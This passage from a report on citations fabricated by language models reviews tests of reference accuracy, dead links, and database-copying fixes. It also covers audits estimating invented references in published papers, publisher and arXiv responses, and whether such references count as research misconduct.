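The drop for recent papers is harder to interpret, because search engines and databases take time to index new work. OpenAI gives October 2024 as GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, so the model should not have been able to recall AI papers from 2025 or 2026. Yet it got 60% of the details right for the 2025 papers and 35% for the 2026 ones, a difference that probably comes from the search. The researchers also could not see whether a model had copied a detail from a web page or rebuilt it from memory. Gemini's accuracy fell only about 10 points between popular and recent papers, compared with 39 for Claude, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how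 well each system searches.

The orthopaedic study of ChatGPT-5 tested a more open request. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT the same 70 questions, based on treatment guidelines, and requested supporting references. Of the 2,736 references, 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were fully correct. Only 28 of the 350 answers had an error-free reference list. The fabrication rate may be too high, because the students counted any work missing from PubMed as fabricated, and PubMed leaves out many books and some journals. ChatGPT could search the web, but *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* does not record when it did so, and the students ran no comparison with search off. The low rate could therefore come from search, a better model or a well-studied subject.

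Xu and colleagues compared models with and without web search and found almost no benefit from it. Across their 13 models, the average fabrication rate was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it. For ten of the models, the rate changed by less than four points. GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59% with search, while the rate for Baidu's ERNIE fell from 76% to 68%. This is weak evidence against search, because the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning at the same time and reached all the models through an outside service instead of each developer's own search tool. The models may also have made little use of the search results.

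### Links that lead nowhere

Models with web search still give some dead links, although a link should be the easiest thing for them to get right because the search has just returned it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten such systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not open. They looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that rule, 3% to 13% of the links were invented.

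The archive is incomplete, so some of those links may have led to real pages that have since disappeared, but the differences between systems are still informative. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, at 13.3% of more than 11,000 links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once worked. The archive had no copy of any dead link in four smaller sets from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Rao and colleagues could not inspect the systems, but they suggest that these models wrote some links without taking them from search results.

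After three newer models had answered, the team gave them a tool that tests whether a link opens and let them revise their answers. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed the test.

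### Copying the record from a database

Software can also copy the reference from a database so that the model doesn't have to write it. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested this with DBLP, a database of computer science publications. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 rough descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for the full records. In one condition, the model searched the web. In the other two, it searched DBLP, and then either the model wrote out the record or software copied it. The table gives averages over three runs.

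| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

In the copying version, the model searches DBLP, chooses a paper, and passes on only the code that identifies its record. The software uses the code to fetch the record and saves it to a file. Because the model never retypes names or page numbers, it cannot change them. A made-up code normally produces an error message instead of a plausible reference. With web search alone, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers it could not find.

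Copying does not ensure that the model chooses the right paper. About 15% of the records were for the wrong paper, whether the model or the software wrote them out, mostly because the descriptions were vague enough to fit several papers. Szeider points out that in normal use the model could ask which paper the user meant.

His results also show that a model can write out a database record without inventing anything. In this test, the model left out many details but got none wrong. Copying a record rules out wrong details, whereas a model that rewrites one may introduce them.

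Rao and Callison-Burch found that rewriting sometimes introduced errors. They gave GPT-5 and Claude a database lookup to use alongside web search, and let each model write the final record. The share of fully correct records rose to about 70% for both, but 4.8% of the details that had been right without the lookup were now wrong or missing. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models wrote every record afresh.

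A separate lookup worked better. The researchers' software fetched the database record, and the model then only had to correct its earlier answer against it. Across all three models, fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the correct details were lost. But the software had an advantage because it searched with each paper's web address, DOI or title from the test data. Someone with only a rough description would first have to find the right paper. Databases also have gaps. When GPT-5 and Claude did their own lookups, 11% of them returned nothing, or 15% for recent papers.

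## Invented references in published papers

Walters and Wilder were too optimistic in 2023 when they expected, following Orduña-Malea and Cabezas-Clavijo, that few fabricated citations would reach the final versions of published articles. Four teams have since audited published work, and all four found invented references that had passed peer review and became more common in 2025 or 2026. These are still a small fraction of all references, but the exact fraction is unknown. The two largest audits covered the same archive of biomedical papers, and their estimates differ more than twentyfold.

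### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (A different Zhao team tested date limits.) The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The team measured how much the share of references that failed to match a database had risen since ChatGPT came out. They measured the rise because some references have always failed to match, due to misprints, software errors or gaps in the databases. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

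Their software first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaned-up titles cut it to 1.54%. Finally, the team looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing the same title.

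The share of references still unmatched stayed roughly level until late 2022, so the team used that level as a baseline. They then used a regression to estimate how far each later month exceeded it. For example, if 1.0% of references had been unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% afterwards, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%. The table gives the actual estimates for August 2025.

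| Archive | Papers checked, all years | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team projected 146,932 invented references across the four archives for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, so the projection depends mostly on that archive. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but 767 invented references at 1.91% imply only about 40,000 references in total that month, so its rate is probably less stable than the others.

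There is decent evidence that language models caused much of the rise. arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern held for individual papers. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many good ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all. These papers also came from people who had published less. On arXiv, their senior authors had 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers.

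Peer review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Some of these may be real works missing from the databases, which authors had no reason to delete, so the figure for references that were truly invented could be lower. arXiv's moderators, who screen submissions but don't audit reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8%.

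### Flagging individual references

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models, published the other large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. His team flagged individual references instead of estimating an excess. They scanned 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

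Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with a PubMed number, the software fetched the record for that number and compared it with the printed reference. If the two differed, it filtered out false alarms and then searched for the title in the same four databases used in the test of 26 models. The team again called a reference fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and recorded an error if the title belonged to a real paper with a different number. They estimated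 the system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real works.

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that contained invented references. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references Copilot produced match nothing in public databases.

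### Why the two estimates differ

The PubMed Central papers in the sample Zhao and colleagues used average 51 references each. At that length, their rate of 0.27% equals roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, about 24 times the highest rate in the *Lancet* audit. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz's team found in more than three years.

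The difference in dates widens the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues give a rate for August 2025, whereas the 56.9 comes from early 2026, after several more months of growth. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) gives a *Lancet* rate of 51.3 for the last quarter of 2025, which makes the gap 27-fold.

Most of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team checked only references that had a PubMed number, excluding the other 23%. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the team could catch an invented reference only if a person or software had attached a wrong number to it.

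Scaling up the *Lancet* count to cover the missing 23% would narrow the gap only from 24-fold to about 19-fold, so this explanation works only if invented references are much more common among those excluded. Even if every invented reference in the estimate by Zhao and colleagues were in that group, they would make up only about 1.2% of it. Checking a random sample of the excluded references by hand would test this explanation.

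The filters may also have removed some fabricated references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz's team estimated how many of the references they flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed.

Zhao and colleagues may also have overestimated the rate. Their subtraction is accurate only if ordinary matching failures stayed as common as they were before ChatGPT. If authors now cite more works that are too new or obscure to be in the databases, those works add to the excess. Real papers whose titles a model has garbled also add to it. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The true rate is probably several times higher, but the evidence for a rate as high as 0.27% is indirect.

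### Checking by hand

Two smaller teams checked suspicious references themselves. Xu and colleagues, who also tested 13 models, used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, published from 2020 to 2025. The software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month looking them up.

| Result of the hand check | References | Share of those flagged |
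|---|---|---|
| Real work, found by further searching | 1,301 | 51% |
| Website or other non-academic source | 490 | 19% |
| Real work with a badly wrong title or other details | 136 | 5% |
| Untraceable | 603 | 24% |

The 603 untraceable references appeared in 486 papers, or 0.86% of the total. Including the badly wrong references, the share of papers affected stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Subtracting the earlier average, as Zhao and colleagues did, leaves about 0.7% of the 2025 papers, or roughly 105 out of 14,607, above the number expected from the earlier rate.

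In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used a stricter test in their own field, computing education. From 113,588 references in papers published since 2021, they selected 464 suspicious ones and searched for each by hand. They counted a reference as invented only if they could show that some of its details were false. Thirty references in 14 papers met that standard, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

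Only 13 of the 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 gave a real paper's title but made up some or all of its authors, as the 26 models in the biomedical test often did. One credited a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not written it. The three larger audits looked for titles that don't exist, so they would have missed most such references.

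Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, whose answers suggest why reviewers miss invented references. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 41.5% pasted in reference data without checking it. These percentages are rough because the survey had only 94 usable responses, some from people who had followed a link on social media.

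### Who or what invented them

An untraceable reference is not enough to identify which model wrote it, or to show that a model wrote it at all. One of the 603 was in a 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT's release, that cites "Heimdallr", a paper missing from the proceedings of the 2021 conference it supposedly appeared in. Another names a 2018 article that several papers by the same group of researchers cite. That article may be an internal document that outsiders can't get. Software can also spread errors without inventing anything. Sixteen papers cited a real paper under the same wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on the website OpenReview.

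The audits also cannot distinguish careless authors from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Topaz's team found signs of both. In one cancer journal, a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique had 18 invented references among the 30 they checked, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists. In a surgical journal, two people were core coauthors of 11 papers on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria, which together had 15 invented references. That looks like a paper mill, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, which could equally have come from a careless author or a mill.

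Any automated count can flag real works as invented, because databases have gaps. Xu and colleagues searched by hand for the works their software had flagged and found half of them. An invented reference that several papers have copied could also pass a check for existence, because Google Scholar creates entries for cited works even if nobody can find them. This second error may be growing, since Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024.

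### What journals and archives do about them

arXiv has gone furthest. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. As Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports, he reasoned that nothing else in such a paper could be trusted. After the ban, authors would have to get their work accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it.

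In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat more flexible rule to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. It normally holds all coauthors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the collaboration impose the main penalty.

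Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban widely. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of offending papers a year would each need a ruling and perhaps an appeal, and that enforcing the rule selectively would do little to deter anyone. The hand checks support his first point, since most of the references that software flagged turned out to be real works or harmless variants.

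Other publishers and conferences mostly rely on rejecting or retracting papers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society and publisher, warns that it may retract papers over problems caused by AI, and some computing education venues reject submissions with fabricated references before review, as Denny and colleagues report. The *Science* journals already check references with automated tools, and a spokesperson said they had found no invented references in their published papers, according to 李 and 梅.

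Corrections can be slow or absent. In November 2025, a Springer Nature pharmacy journal published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article and credited it to a founder of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. A year later, the journal had not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Taylor & Francis took about six months to retract an editorial by an education journal's editors, who could not explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

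### Whether it is misconduct

Retraction corrects the record, but a finding of research misconduct can end a career. United States federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication as making up "data or results". Most references give credit or background, so they are neither data nor results, and a paper's findings would stand without them.

In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue that some references count as data. For example, a systematic review might conclude that 5 of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug, when a chatbot invented all five. The finding would then depend on articles that don't exist, which is much like depending on made-up measurements. They would apply the same reasoning to studies that analyse patterns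 in publications.

Investigators must also show that the author acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The US Public Health Service's 2024 rules define recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini think that using a chatbot's references without checking them meets this definition, because the risk is so well known. Few misconduct findings have been based on recklessness alone.

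They had previously held the opposite view, and knew of no other expert who had publicly called invented references misconduct. They answer two objections. The first is that they stretch the rules beyond their purpose, and they reply that they are applying an existing principle to a new technology. The second is that universities would be overwhelmed with allegations, and they reply that most invented references would not qualify as misconduct and that nobody has to search old papers for offenders.

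The claim that references can be data is the weakest step in the argument. Resnik and Hosseini cite an American definition of data, which covers factual material needed to validate findings, and a European one that they consider similar. But the European definition explicitly excludes scientific publications, so it supports the claim less well. Even under the American definition, an investigator would have to show that a review's conclusion depended on the invented works. This could plausibly be shown for a systematic review that counts studies, but it would be much harder for a review that mentions an invented paper in passing. The question matters most for review articles, which had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers in the *Lancet* audit.
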